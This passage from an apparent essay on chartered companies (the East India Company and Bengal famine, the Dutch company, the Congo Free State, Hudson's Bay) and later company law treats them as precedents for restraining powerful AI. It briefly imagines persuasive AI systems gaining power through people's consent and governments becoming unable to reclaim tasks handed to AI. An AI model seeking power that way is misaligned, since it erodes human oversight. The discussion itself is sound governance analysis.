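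The remaining advantages depend on other people's consent. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems cannot own property or vote, earn nothing, and are distrusted everywhere, which keeps most of them from gaining much power. But they are very persuasive speakers, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly give them power.

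## How the East India Company gained power and lost it

The English East India Company had an army as well as the contracts, lobbying and lawsuits that modern companies use to get their way. By the 1850s it governed about half of the Indian subcontinent directly and dominated most of the rest, although it belonged to shareholders in London. The British Parliament gradually ended its trade, then took its territory and finally dissolved it. The company is probably the best-known example of a dangerously powerful company being brought under control, although it was the British who gained that control and not the Indians it had governed.

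### From a charter to a province

The Company was a chartered company, which a ruler or parliament creates by special grant, often with a trade monopoly and powers to govern or make war. On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted the charter, which gave a group of London merchants a monopoly of English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and Cape Horn, at first for 15 years. Later monarchs added to the Company's powers. Bhambra (2025) explains in *Empires, Famine, and the Significance of the Political Economy of Colonialism* that the Company could appoint officials abroad, prosecute offenders, mint money and wage war on non-Christians.

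For a long time the Company was too weak to make much use of these powers. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India. It lost, and had to pay the emperor a large fine before it could trade again. It was vulnerable at home too, because its monopoly depended on the Crown and Parliament. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that the Company had spent about £80,000 on bribes in 1693 while trying to secure its privileges. In 1698 Parliament authorised a rival company whose backers had lent the government £2 million. The two companies merged in 1709.

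The directors also had trouble controlling their own employees, because London was six to eight months away by ship. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, used logs, ledgers and letters from 4,572 voyages to trace where the Company's ships went. By 1680 the Company had given up trading between Asian ports and wanted its captains to load their goods and come home. Many instead stayed longer in the East, using the Company's ships to buy goods in one port and sell them in another for their own profit. The Company condemned this but did not ban private trade altogether. According to Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How did the East India Company become the most powerful business* (2014), the directors gave employees the right to trade within Asia for themselves while working for the Company.

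Erikson and Bearman argue that the captains' disobedience was a large part of the Company's success. Asian trade at the time consisted of separate regional markets, and the captains connected them by trading on differences in price. This gave the Company better information and other suppliers to turn to when one market failed. Neither the captains nor the directors had planned this network. The residual loss that Jensen and Meckling count among agency costs was arguably a gain in this case.

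The Company gained its first large territory in a similarly unplanned way. In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured Calcutta, the Company's main base in the province. Robert Clive retook the town and defeated the nawab at Plassey on 23 June 1757, with about 3,000 men against roughly 50,000. Clive had settled much of the outcome beforehand by plotting with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne. Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. Once he was nawab, Mir Jafar rewarded Clive with £234,000, and a parliamentary committee later counted over £2 million in gifts to the Company's men in Bengal within a decade. The directors had not ordered the coup, and could hardly have done so, since it took more than a year to get an answer from London.

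Employees then claimed exemption from Bengal's internal customs duties for their private trade. A later nawab, Mir Qasim, removed their advantage by abolishing the duties for everyone, and the Company's council in Calcutta went to war with him. The Company won a decisive battle at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765, the defeated Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which had about 30 million inhabitants.

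From then on, Indian taxes could pay for the Company's soldiers and for the goods it shipped to Britain. Popular histories often put its army at 260,000 men by 1803. According to firmer figures, it had well over 200,000 Indian soldiers, plus British troops, on the eve of the 1857 rebellion. In their conversation, Lewis and Runciman mention this army as a sign that the line between companies and states used to be more blurred.

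### The famine of 1769–70

Bengal's main rice crop, harvested in December, partly failed in 1768 and withered in 1769 when the rains stopped in September. *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868), by the British official William Hunter, uses the Company's records to reconstruct what followed. People sold their cattle, then their tools, then their children, and ate the grain they needed for sowing. Smallpox spread, and hungry crowds carried disease from village to village. Good harvests in September and December 1770 ended the famine.

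The Council in Calcutta was slow to recognise the famine, partly because it judged the state of the country by tax receipts. In late January 1770 the Council's president, John Cartier, told London that one district was suffering badly enough to need a small tax reduction. Ten days later the Council reported great distress, but added that it had not yet found any failure in the revenue. The receipts had held up because the collectors were strict, and the harder they pressed people to pay, the less the receipts reflected the famine.

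Hunter's numbers for the first two years, and those that Warren Hastings sent to the directors in 1772 for the next two, show how little the famine interrupted taxation:

| Tax year, from April | Land revenue collected |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | £1,525,000 |
| 1769–70, when the main crop failed | £1,315,000 |
| 1770–71, when most of the deaths occurred | £1,401,000 |
| 1771–72 | £1,533,000 |

In the year of the crop failure, the Company waived less than 5 percent of the revenue it was due. On the advice of its Indian finance minister, Mohammed Reza Khan, it then added 10 percent to the next year's demand, bringing it to within £1,000 of what the Company had collected before the drought. Bhambra writes that the Company took more in 1770–71 than in any previous year, but by Hastings's figures, collections did not pass the level of 1768–69 until 1771–72.

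If a fraction *d* of taxpayers disappears and the total stays the same, each survivor's share changes to

new share = old share / (1 − *d*)

If the total tax stays fixed, losing a sixth of the taxpayers raises each survivor's share by 20 percent, and losing a third raises it by half. A charge called *najai* explicitly made survivors cover the rents of neighbours who had died or fled, as Hastings explained in a letter that Bhambra quotes. Hastings, who had become governor of Bengal in 1772, admitted that revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard".

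Hunter calculates that the Company spent at most £9,000 on relief, about 0.7 percent of that year's revenue. The Council also banned the hoarding and export of grain. Hunter thought the ban on hoarding did harm, because merchants who might have stored rice for the worst months stayed out of the trade. Rice stayed cheap early in the famine, so people had less reason to ration it, and the price later rose to as much as five times its earlier level in some places.

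Some of the Company's people seem to have profited. Witnesses accused its employees' agents of stopping grain boats and forcing farmers to sell their seed. The directors suspected senior Company employees and repeatedly wrote angry letters demanding names. Reza Khan, who had himself exposed abuses by the English, was the only high official to stand trial, and he was acquitted.

Even well-meaning directors could not have organised relief from London. The first serious warning left Calcutta in November 1769, so it would have arrived between May and July 1770. Orders sent in reply could hardly have reached Bengal before November, when the famine was almost over. The directors could try to punish their agents afterwards, but they had to rely on those agents to find out what had happened.

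### Why estimates of the deaths differ

The usual figure of ten million deaths rests on two guesses. Hastings toured Bengal and estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Hunter combined this with an estimate, made twenty years after the famine, that 24 to 30 million people remained. A third of 30 million is ten million. But if those 24 to 30 million were the remaining two thirds, then 12 to 15 million had died, or fewer if the population had grown since the famine.

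Historians have since lowered the figure. *The famine of 1770* (McLane, 1993) puts the loss at between a sixth and a third of the population, which would be five to ten million people out of 30 million. In 2000 the historian Rajat Datta estimated only about 1.2 million. In 2018 the demographer Tim Dyson thought ten million very unlikely and suspected that even five million might be too high, but he gave no number of his own.

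The figures differ so widely because nobody had counted the population. Few of the Company's officials travelled far from Calcutta, and their reports of deaths came disproportionately from the worst districts. Parts of the south-east had a fair harvest and even exported grain. Many farmers who vanished from their villages had moved elsewhere, and birth rates usually fall in a famine, so a district's population could fall by far more than the number of people who died there. Hunter adds that local revenue officials had a motive to exaggerate the famine, because a severe one made their tax collection look more impressive. The lower estimates deal with these problems better, though they also depend on patchy records, and even the lowest would make the famine one of the worst disasters of the century.

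### What the Company contributed

The Company did not cause the drought. *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (Roy, 2016) emphasises two years of erratic rainfall and the smallpox epidemic, and argues that political explanations of Indian famines exaggerate what governments could have done with the money and knowledge they had. Transport was a serious obstacle. Hunter observes that even a bumper harvest could damage the revenue, because the cost of moving the grain used up whatever it sold for.

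Bhambra puts much more of the blame on the Company. In her account, Mughal rulers commonly reduced taxes and distributed food when harvests failed, and one historian found no record of a serious famine in Bengal under their rule. When collectors refused to press people for taxes in hard times, the Company replaced them with men who had no ties to the area. Datta rejects the idea that colonial taxation made these crises different in kind, because earlier states also had regressive taxes.

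Both sides are probably right about different parts of the disaster. By the spring of 1770 no government could have moved enough food to save everyone, but the Company could have waived taxes without transporting anything. The tax of 1769–70 took cash from farmers whose main crop had just failed, and this very likely killed some people. The increase for the following year and the *najai* probably did more damage to the recovery. McLane infers that the Company's refusal to lower its demands left landholders less able to support their dependents and replace dead labourers. Landholders might have kept the benefit of a tax cut for themselves, and nobody can say how many lives it would have saved.

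### The loan and the first laws

Investors expected the taxes of Bengal to make them rich, and the Company's shareholders doubled their dividend within two years. From 1767 the British government took £400,000 a year from the Company. According to Bhambra, the government used this money to cut the land tax on British property owners by a quarter. The government was the institution best placed to restrain the Company, but it now had a share in the proceeds.

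The boom ended in June 1772, when the London banker Alexander Fordyce fled to France after losing a large bet that the Company's shares would fall. His bank failed, others followed, and credit tightened across Europe. The Company had warehouses full of unsold tea, and it had to pay customs duties and bills arriving from Bengal. It could not borrow enough from the Bank of England, so it asked the government for help.

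Borah argues in *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* that the famine led to the financial crisis. The famine certainly left Bengal with less to send to Britain, but so did the cost of the army, and Fordyce's losses set off the bank failures. The dissertation *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine* makes the safer claim that the Company was mismanaged and nearly went bankrupt within a few years of taking on the government of a province.

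In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million and limited its dividend until it repaid the money. In return, the Company had to accept the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general, a council of four and a Supreme Court in Calcutta, forbade senior officials to accept gifts or trade on their own account, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about Indian revenue and war. Reports of the famine had also caused an outcry and, according to the Environment & Society Portal, a debate in Europe about British rule in India. But Parliament was able to impose its terms because the Company had run out of money.

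The new system worked badly at first. Hastings, the first governor-general, had one of the council's five votes, and three of the councillors arrived from London determined to oppose him. They outvoted him on most matters until one of them died in 1776.

### The Board of Control

After expensive wars in southern and western India, the Company asked for financial relief again in 1783. Charles James Fox proposed a bill to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, and George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, then dismissed the government. William Pitt's India Act of 1784 let the directors keep their trade and the right to appoint officials, but allowed a Board of Control of six privy councillors to read and rewrite their orders on war, revenue and government.

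One of the Board's early decisions was an example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The nawabs of Arcot, in the south-east, owed money to the Company and had borrowed from its employees to repay it. Menon's *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis of the Eighteenth Century* describes how the employees charged usurious interest and took the land revenue of fertile districts as security. Several of these creditors had acquired seats or allies in Parliament. The directors wanted to investigate which debts were genuine, but the Board overruled them and had the debts paid from local revenue. The politician Edmund Burke accused ministers of buying votes with the money of Indian peasants.

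The Act also declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the wish, honour and policy of the nation. The Company's armies nevertheless defeated Mysore in 1792 and 1799 and the Marathas in 1818, and annexed the Punjab in 1849, often with the Board's approval. Pitt's Act had moved much of the power over the Company from its directors to ministers, but ministers had few lasting objections to expanding the empire.

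The Company did get better at controlling individual officials. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786 to 1793, paid tax collectors much higher salaries and forbade them to trade. Higher pay is a standard remedy for a principal–agent problem, since a well-paid official has more to lose by cheating. The changes served the directors well, but Cornwallis also excluded Indians from senior posts.

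### The trial of Warren Hastings

Burke meanwhile persuaded the House of Commons to impeach Hastings, which meant prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The trial opened in Westminster Hall in February 1788. The charges concerned corruption, and extortion from the ruler of Benares and from the mother and grandmother of the ruler of Awadh. They did not cover the famine, which happened before Hastings governed Bengal, and no official ever stood trial in Britain for it.

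The case lasted until April 1795, although the Lords sat on it for only about 145 days. Only 29 peers voted, and they acquitted Hastings. He spent around £70,000 on his defence, and the Company gave him a pension.

The trial showed that the man who had ruled Bengal could be tried in London for his conduct there, which must have worried other officials who planned to retire to England. It's hard to tell how far it changed their behaviour, because Cornwallis's reforms began before the trial and removed many of the temptations to misconduct. The trial was a poor way to establish what had happened in India, because it consisted of seven years of speeches to a dwindling audience.

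### Losing trade, territory and existence

From 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's charter for twenty years at a time, and merchants outside London used each renewal to attack the monopoly. In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to them but left the Company its monopoly of tea and of trade with China. In 1833 Parliament ended that monopoly too and told the Company to stop trading, but the Company went on governing India, rather like a contractor.

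In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Their grievances included annexations, conditions of service and a rumour that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat. British forces suppressed the rebellion with great brutality, and Parliament transferred the Company's territories and armies to the Crown in 1858. The Company continued to exist legally until 1 June 1874, mainly to pay its shareholders.

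Regulatory lag is the delay between a harm and an effective rule. Counting from the famine of 1770 gives the following delays:

| Year | Check on the Company | What prompted it | Years since 1770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | State loan and Regulating Act | Near-bankruptcy | 3 |
| 1784 | Board of Control | Costly wars and another request for money | 14 |
| 1788 | Trial of Hastings opens | Burke's campaign in Parliament | 18 |
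| 1813 | Loss of the India monopoly | Expiry of the charter and lobbying by rivals | 43 |
| 1833 | End of all trade | Expiry of the charter and lobbying by rivals | 63 |
| 1858 | End of Company rule | Rebellion | 88 |
| 1874 | Dissolution | Date set for buying out the shareholders | 104 |

Company rule ended 93 years after the grant of the *diwani* and 101 years after Plassey. Hardly anyone who lived through the famine can have been alive by then. Slow ships explain at most a year or two of that gap, and politics explains the rest.

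The 88 years are still an awkward measure of lag, because the transfer of power in 1858 was not an effective rule against famine. Bhambra reports that famines became more frequent and more deadly in the first forty years after the Crown replaced the Company.

The first response took only three years, but it came because the Company happened to run out of money. If the Company had stayed solvent, Parliament would have had much less leverage and would still have been receiving its £400,000 from the Company. An AI system might be making a lot of money while it did serious damage.

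### Who was pursuing what

For much of this history, the Company looks more like a group of individuals acting under a shared name than a single agent. The directors wanted steady dividends and repeatedly told their employees to avoid wars, which were expensive, but the employees wanted to get rich quickly and get home alive. Clive's coup, the war over customs duties and the loans to Arcot all served employees better than shareholders. This fits Jensen and Meckling's view that only the individuals in a firm have goals.

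Conquest sped up after Cornwallis curbed private trade, so private greed cannot be the whole explanation. The historian Philip Stern offers a better one for this later period. He calls the Company a "company-state", a body that governed people from early in its history and was never simply a business. By the late seventeenth century, according to Stern as quoted by Bhambra, the Company saw itself as "both a sovereign sea power and a corporate tributary to the Mughal empire".

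An organization funded by taxes has its own reasons to expand, because more territory brings in more revenue. Holding that territory takes a bigger army, which in turn needs more revenue. The Company often stationed troops in an Indian state at the ruler's expense and took land when the ruler fell behind on the payments. In the 1840s and 1850s it also annexed states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. Expansion continued even though Parliament had declared against conquest. The directors had Richard Wellesley recalled as governor-general in 1805 after his conquests ran up enormous debts, but the Company kept most of the land, and later governors-general took more.

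The opium trade is an even clearer case of adjusting to an obstacle. The Company needed something to sell in China to pay for tea, but the Chinese government had banned opium. So the Company stopped carrying the drug in its own ships. It controlled production in Bengal, auctioned the opium to private merchants in Calcutta, and let them smuggle it into China. The money reached the Company's treasury in Canton, where it paid for tea, and the Company could say it had obeyed the ban.

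By this stage the Company was a goal-pursuing artifact by the definition used here, and a good candidate for a group agent. After 1784, however, ministers could rewrite its orders, which makes it harder to say whose goal it was pursuing. From then on, the British government was part of the agent that conquered India.

The Company came to serve its owners better without treating Indians much better. Erikson and Bearman note that the resources it gained after Plassey enabled it to control its captains. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this improved direct alignment but did little for social alignment. Corrupt tax collectors could harm peasants, but so could honest ones who collected the full amount during a drought.

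### Whether Britain tamed it

There is a good case that Parliament kept control of the East India Company. The Company had a larger army than most states, yet Parliament abolished its powers without using force. The Company never seriously considered armed resistance, and had little reason to think it could resist, because it depended on Britain. Its shareholders, creditors and directors lived there, its senior officials meant to retire there, and British courts could try them.

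The expiry date on the Company's charter was especially useful. It meant the Company had to win a political fight to keep its powers, whereas most regulators have to win one to take powers away. The Company also had to give something up at each renewal. Governments could likewise give powerful AI systems licenses that expire unless renewed. That would help only while the system, or its owner, still needed permission to operate.

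The case looks much weaker from the point of view of people in Bengal. Indians had no votes in Parliament or, with few exceptions, in the Company, and none of the laws that restrained it required their consent. In 1690, when the Mughal emperor was stronger than the Company, Indians could restrain it themselves, but by 1770 they no longer could. The 1857 rebellion did end the Company's rule, but the rebels had wanted to expel the British, and India remained under British rule through a viceroy.

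When Parliament ended the Company's trade in 1833, it guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5 percent, or £630,000 a year, paid out of Indian taxes. It also gave them the right to twice the face value of their shares when the state eventually bought them out.

One of the conditions listed earlier for a precedent is that the artificial agent must be more powerful than the people it affects. The Company was more powerful than the people of Bengal but less powerful than the British state, so its history contains two precedents. Britain's experience suggests that a body can govern millions and command an army, and still lose that power through an act of Parliament. The people of Bengal could not restrain the Company, and their experience suggests that people in that position may have to wait for a stronger agent to do it for its own reasons. After the British state took over from the Company,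 it kept the army, the land tax and most of the officials, and ruled India for another 89 years.

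## How other chartered companies and the Congo Free State ended

The East India Company's history suggests two promising restraints: a charter that expires, and a bankruptcy that lets a government impose terms. But one company is weak evidence, and others that had expiring charters and ran out of money ended differently. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, apply Stern's term "company-state" to a class of chartered companies. They think European states in the 1600s were too weak to trade and fight on the far side of the world, so rulers created these companies and lent the necessary powers to merchants who would bear the cost.

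### The Dutch East India Company

In the 1590s Dutch merchants sent so many competing fleets to Asia that spices became cheap in Europe and profits fell. Their government was at war with Spain and Portugal and wanted a rich ally with ships, so in March 1602 it pushed the merchants into a single company. The charter gave the company a monopoly of Dutch trade with Asia for 21 years and the right to sign treaties, build forts, enlist soldiers and wage war. The company's governors in Asia had to report to the States General, the Dutch federal assembly, but the assembly rarely interfered (Koot 2017, *The VOC, the Dutch East India Company, 1602-1799*).

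The company's worst single act was the conquest of the Banda Islands, then the only important source of nutmeg and mace. The Bandanese stood in the way of a monopoly because they kept selling to other buyers, including the English, despite agreements the Dutch had pressed on them. In 1621 the governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded. His forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants, and the company brought in slaves to work the nutmeg groves in their place. The directors could hardly blame disobedient employees, as their English counterparts could after Plassey. Isnaeni (2010), in *The VOC genocide*, quotes their order to an earlier admiral to conquer the spice islands "either through negotiation or violence".

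Histories usually say that about 15,000 people lived on the Banda Islands and about 1,000 remained, and some infer that Coen killed 14,000. Van Pagee once accepted this, but she writes in *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda* (2024) that she changed her mind after meeting descendants of islanders who had left before the invasion. Their community still lives in the Kei Islands, further east. The missing 14,000 clearly include people who escaped, but family histories can't show how many, so the number killed remains unknown. Van Pagee still calls the conquest an attempted genocide.

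The company served its shareholders little better. According to the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, the charter entitled them to see the accounts and withdraw their capital after ten years. The directors allowed neither, and the States General backed the directors. Until 1647 the directors also received a percentage of what the company spent on fitting out ships, so they gained from expansion whether or not it was profitable.

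The charter's expiry date did little to restrain the company. Dutch towns and provinces that might have objected to renewal asked for seats on the company's boards in return for their support, and in wartime the States General asked for money or naval help. The company's conduct in Asia did not come up until late in the eighteenth century. By contrast, merchants attacked the English monopoly at each renewal. An expiry date therefore helps only if someone with a say in the renewal wants to take the powers away and won't accept money or favours instead.

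Between 1690 and 1760 the Dutch East India Company paid out more in dividends than it earned, and its bookkeeping hid how unprofitable parts of the business were. A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 cost it 43 million guilders and wiped out its remaining capital. Koot reports that the States General then provided 58 million guilders by 1790 and about as much again afterwards. Britain had used a much smaller rescue to impose the Regulating Act, whereas the main Dutch reform of 1786 only added six directors to the Amsterdam board. The Dutch reform may have been so limited partly because the company and its supervisors were closely tied. In 1780, all but six of its 67 directors belonged to the families that governed Dutch towns.

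Only a revolution removed the directors. French troops invaded in 1795, and the new Batavian Republic nationalised the company, took over its debts of 120 million guilders and let its charter expire on the last day of 1799. That was 178 years after the conquest of Banda. The company's Asian territories became a Dutch colony, where slavery remained legal until 1860.

### The Congo Free State

The Congo Free State was a much later and faster case. In 1884–85 the Belgian king, Leopold II, persuaded the European powers and the United States to recognise a huge territory in central Africa as belonging to him personally, not to Belgium. From 1891 his decrees claimed the land's rubber and ivory for the state, just as demand for rubber tyres was growing. He leased large areas to concession companies in which his state held shares, such as the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company. The companies and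 the state's officers set rubber quotas for villages and enforced them by taking hostages, flogging and shooting.

Officers also worried that their soldiers were wasting ammunition on hunting, so many demanded a severed hand for each cartridge used, as proof that it had killed a person. Some soldiers hunted anyway and cut hands from living people to account for the cartridges, so the check made the violence worse.

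Estimates of the death toll vary even more than for Bengal. *King Leopold's Ghost* (Hicks, 2024), a post about Adam Hochschild's book of the same name, gives the best-known figure, ten million. This figure comes from assuming that the population halved, to about ten million in the 1920s. The fact-checking site Lenz cites the historian Jan Vansina for the halving, but also gives a lower estimate by the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson, who thinks the population was 10.5 to 15 million in 1885 and fell by half a million to five million. Both estimates use roughly the same later population, so the dispute is mainly about how many people lived there before anyone counted them. As in Bengal, part of any fall is due to people fleeing and to births that didn't happen, and epidemics caused some of the deaths.

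Hochschild wrote that the deaths were of genocidal proportions but not, strictly speaking, genocide, and *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) describes a continuing debate. Leopold wanted labour, so he had no use for an empty country. The Congo therefore illustrates how pursuing one product can kill people on an enormous scale without anyone wanting the deaths for their own sake.

The campaign that ended Leopold's rule began partly with shipping records. E. D. Morel, who worked for a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships returned from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but went out with mostly guns, ammunition and supplies for officials. They carried almost nothing to pay the people who gathered the rubber, so Morel concluded that those people were being forced to work. In 1903 the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river to interview witnesses. Britain published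 his report in 1904, and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association that year. Missionaries supplied testimony and photographs. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry to answer his critics, but it largely confirmed Casement's findings.

Belgium annexed the Congo Free State in November 1908, about 17 years after the first decrees and less than five years after Casement's report. Leopold had the state's archives burned before the annexation, and Belgium promised him 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. The worst of the rubber system ended over the next few years, but forced labour continued.

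The campaign against Leopold had several advantages that Burke lacked when he attacked the East India Company. Its leaders were mostly British and American, and their governments had no share in the rubber profits. Leopold also held his title because other powers recognised it, so they could threaten to withdraw that recognition. And Belgium could take over the territory. Exposure alone had achieved little when the American writer George Washington Williams publicly accused Leopold of atrocities in 1890.

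The Congo Free State is a mixed precedent for controlling artificial agents. Companies did much of the harm, and quotas and commissions pushed their agents further than any order from Brussels could have. But the aim was largely Leopold's, so the case is better evidence about a person using a powerful instrument than about an instrument with goals of its own. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the Free State had good direct alignment with its owner and terrible social alignment. When Belgium replaced Leopold, it could change the system within a few years while keeping many of the officials, as Weber would have predicted of a bureaucracy under new masters.

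### The Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company had legal powers about as dangerous as those of the other chartered companies. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hudson's Bay Company*, its charter of 2 May 1670 granted it exclusive trading rights wherever rivers flowed into Hudson Bay. That area covered roughly a third of modern Canada. The company could raise armies, judge crimes and make war on Indigenous peoples. But it never conquered a territory like Bengal or depopulated one like the Banda Islands. The historian Linda Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's book *Outsourcing Empire* in the London Review of Books, notes that most of its victims were animals with fur.

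Much of the explanation is that the company needed the local people. Cree and other Indigenous hunters and traders supplied the furs, and the company, which had only about sixty agents in the 1670s, could not have replaced them. Nobody could force a few thousand scattered hunters to find beaver in a forest they knew far better than the company did, whereas nutmeg trees stay in one place, so slaves could tend them after the Bandanese had gone. The company also had no land tax to collect, and it discouraged settlers because they would have disturbed the animals.

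The Hudson's Bay Company's treatment of beavers suggests that incentives mattered more than good character. After 1821, the company tried to let beaver numbers recover where it had a monopoly. In the Snake River country, in what is now the north-western United States, it faced American competitors, so it told its trappers to take every beaver they could so that the Americans would have no reason to come.

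The Hudson's Bay Company's record was milder but still harmful. *HBC Royal Charter welcomed in ceremony at Manitoba Museum* (Bickis, 2026) quotes Ovide Mercredi, a former national chief of the Assembly of First Nations, who objects that a king across the ocean granted away lands where Indigenous nations were living. Losing those lands did far more damage after the company had gone, when settlers arrived.

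By the 1860s politicians in London and Canada feared that the United States would move into a territory with few white settlers. The charter had no expiry date, so they negotiated with the company. In 1869–70 the company surrendered the land to the Crown, which transferred it to Canada. Canada paid the company £300,000, and the company kept its trading posts and a twentieth of the fertile land. Nobody had consulted the inhabitants, and the Métis of the Red River, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, set up their own government in protest.

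The company survived for another 155 years, mainly by running shops. Daily Sabah's *Canada’s iconic Hudson’s Bay to close final 6 stores in historic exit* reports that it owed more than a billion Canadian dollars when it sought protection from creditors in March 2025. It closed its last stores on 1 June. Canada had been able to remove the dangerous part of the company without destroying it because the owners cared more about money than about governing. An agent that valued its territory for its own sake, or expected to need it later, would have been harder to buy out.

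### Ending a monopoly, and surviving without profit

Taking away a company's privileges does not always reduce the harm. Charles II chartered the Royal African Company in 1672, with a monopoly of English trade in West Africa, including the slave trade. Merchants outside the company lobbied against the monopoly, and in 1698 Parliament opened the trade to anyone who paid a 10 percent duty. The company had shipped roughly 5,000 enslaved people a year in the 1680s. By the third quarter of the eighteenth century, British ships were carrying about 30,000 a year. Growing demand from plantations would have increased the trade anyway, but competition did not restrain it, because breaking up a monopoly does not address externalities such as the victims' suffering.

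The British South Africa Company, which Cecil Rhodes founded with a royal charter in 1889, shows that the need to earn money is a weak check on an agent whose backers are patient. The company conquered much of what is now Zimbabwe, fought two wars there in the 1890s, and governed it until 1923. Phillips and Sharman class it as a loss-making failure, and it paid no dividend until 1924. Investors who hoped for gold and an owner who wanted an empire kept it going for more than thirty years. In 1922 the colony's voters, nearly all of them white settlers, chose to govern themselves, which left the African majority under another government it could not hold to account.

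### What the endings have in common

| Body | Worst harm | Main kind of ending | Years from harm to ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | Conquest of Banda, 1621 | Insolvency, then absorption by the state | 178 |
| Hudson's Bay Company | Claim to Indigenous land, 1670 | Sale to a state | 200 |
| Royal African Company | Slave trade, from 1672 | Loss of monopoly | 26, but the trade grew |
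| Congo Free State | Forced rubber collection, from 1891 | Exposure and campaign, then absorption by the state | 17 |
| British South Africa Company | Wars of conquest, from 1893 | Transfer to settlers and the Crown | 30 |

Harm to the inhabitants was a major cause of the end only in the Congo Free State, which also ended the quickest. The chartered companies usually ended for financial reasons or because of the ambitions of someone more powerful.

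Phillips and Sharman's general explanation fits this pattern. They argue that conquest made companies less profitable, because armies and administration cost more than the new taxes brought in. Koot's figures for the Dutch company are consistent with this. Between 1740 and 1780, the company needed 28 guilders in subsidy from Europe for every 100 guilders of revenue in Asia. Meanwhile, European states acquired salaried officials, better finances and navies that could suppress piracy, so they no longer needed companies to rule distant territory for them. This explains the timing much better than moral progress does, but it fits the Congo less well, because Belgium took over the Congo partly out of embarrassment.

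If they are right, states took back these powers because they were getting better at the companies' work. With AI, governments might instead hand over a task and then become steadily less able to take it back.

The comparison has a serious selection problem, because these companies are famous for having become powerful or done great harm. Colley complains that many others were "puny and ephemeral". The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal founded companies that they controlled too tightly for investors to trust. Portugal's king raised money for one by threatening converts from Judaism with the Inquisition, and it paid only one dividend. With such failures included, the average chartered company looks much less dangerous than the Dutch one. The failures are less reassuring about AI, because the companies that rulers controlled tightly never became powerful enough to need such control.

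The cases are also not independent, so five such endings are much weaker evidence than five unrelated ones would be. A few European states chartered all the successful companies, founders copied earlier charters, and the same growth of state power helped to end several of them.

The choice of which organizations to call companies also introduces a bias, because history books would probably call a company that permanently escaped its makers a country. The Massachusetts Bay Company came close to such an escape. In 1630 its leaders took their charter across the Atlantic and turned the company into the government of a colony, out of easy reach of the king. The Crown did not get the charter annulled until 1684.

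## How later law restrained companies, and where it fell short

Rulers had some hold over chartered companies because each company needed its own grant, which a ruler could refuse to renew. The UK Parliament's *Joint Stock Companies Act* of 1844 gave up much of that hold by letting any group that met its conditions register a company. Since then governments have mostly restrained companies with general laws, which differ in what they act on:

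| What the law acts on | Legal tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Registration and disclosure | Joint Stock Companies Act, 1844 |
| Size | Antitrust | Break-up of Standard Oil, 1911 |
| Incentives | Taxes and liability | British levy on sugary drinks, 2018 |
| Conduct | Safety rules | Compulsory seat belts in new American cars, 1968 |
| Individuals | Prosecution | 28-year sentence for the head of a peanut company, 2015 |
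| Existence | Dissolution | End of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, 2002 |

The sugar levy worked unusually fast. It applied only to drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, so manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks, and many did so before the levy took effect. Peter Scarborough and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the share of drinks above the threshold had fallen to 15 percent, and that it would have been about half without the levy.

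### Registration and limited liability

William Gladstone proposed the 1844 law partly to prevent fraudulent companies, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. Promoters had been raising money for businesses that barely existed and then vanishing with it. Registration let investors find out who was behind a company, and the Act also required audited balance sheets. But neighbours could not use the register to find out what pollution a company's factory emitted.

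Shareholders were still liable for all of a company's debts. Parliament loosened that check in 1855 by allowing limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they have put in. Suppose a company worth 100 can earn an extra 10 from a cheaper process that has a 5 percent chance of doing 1,000 of damage to its neighbours. The expected damage is 50, which exceeds the gain, so shareholders who had to pay for all the damage would reject the process. If they can lose only the company's 100, their expected loss is 5, which leaves them an expected net gain of 5.

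Limited liability has a good defence. When the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, its shareholders had unlimited liability, and the bank's debts left only 254 of about 1,800 solvent. Most did not know that the directors had been falsifying the accounts. Unlimited liability gave shareholders a strong motive to supervise the managers, but it did not give them the means to do so. Parliament had made supervision harder still in 1856 by dropping compulsory audits for most companies, although that year's *Joint Stock Companies Act* still required a yearly list of shareholders.

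### Breaking up Standard Oil

By 1879 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled 90 percent of the American petroleum business, according to the ABA Journal. In 1882 his partners gave control of their companies to nine trustees, who set prices and output for all the companies. When an Ohio court ordered an end to this arrangement, Standard pretended to comply by selling 64 of the companies to 20 others that it kept.

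The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U S* (1911) upheld an order to break up the group, which by then consisted of a parent company and 33 other corporations. The decision also established the "rule of reason", as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)* notes. Under this rule, antitrust law forbids only unreasonable restraints on trade. Competitors had already cut Standard's share of American refining to about two-thirds before the ruling.

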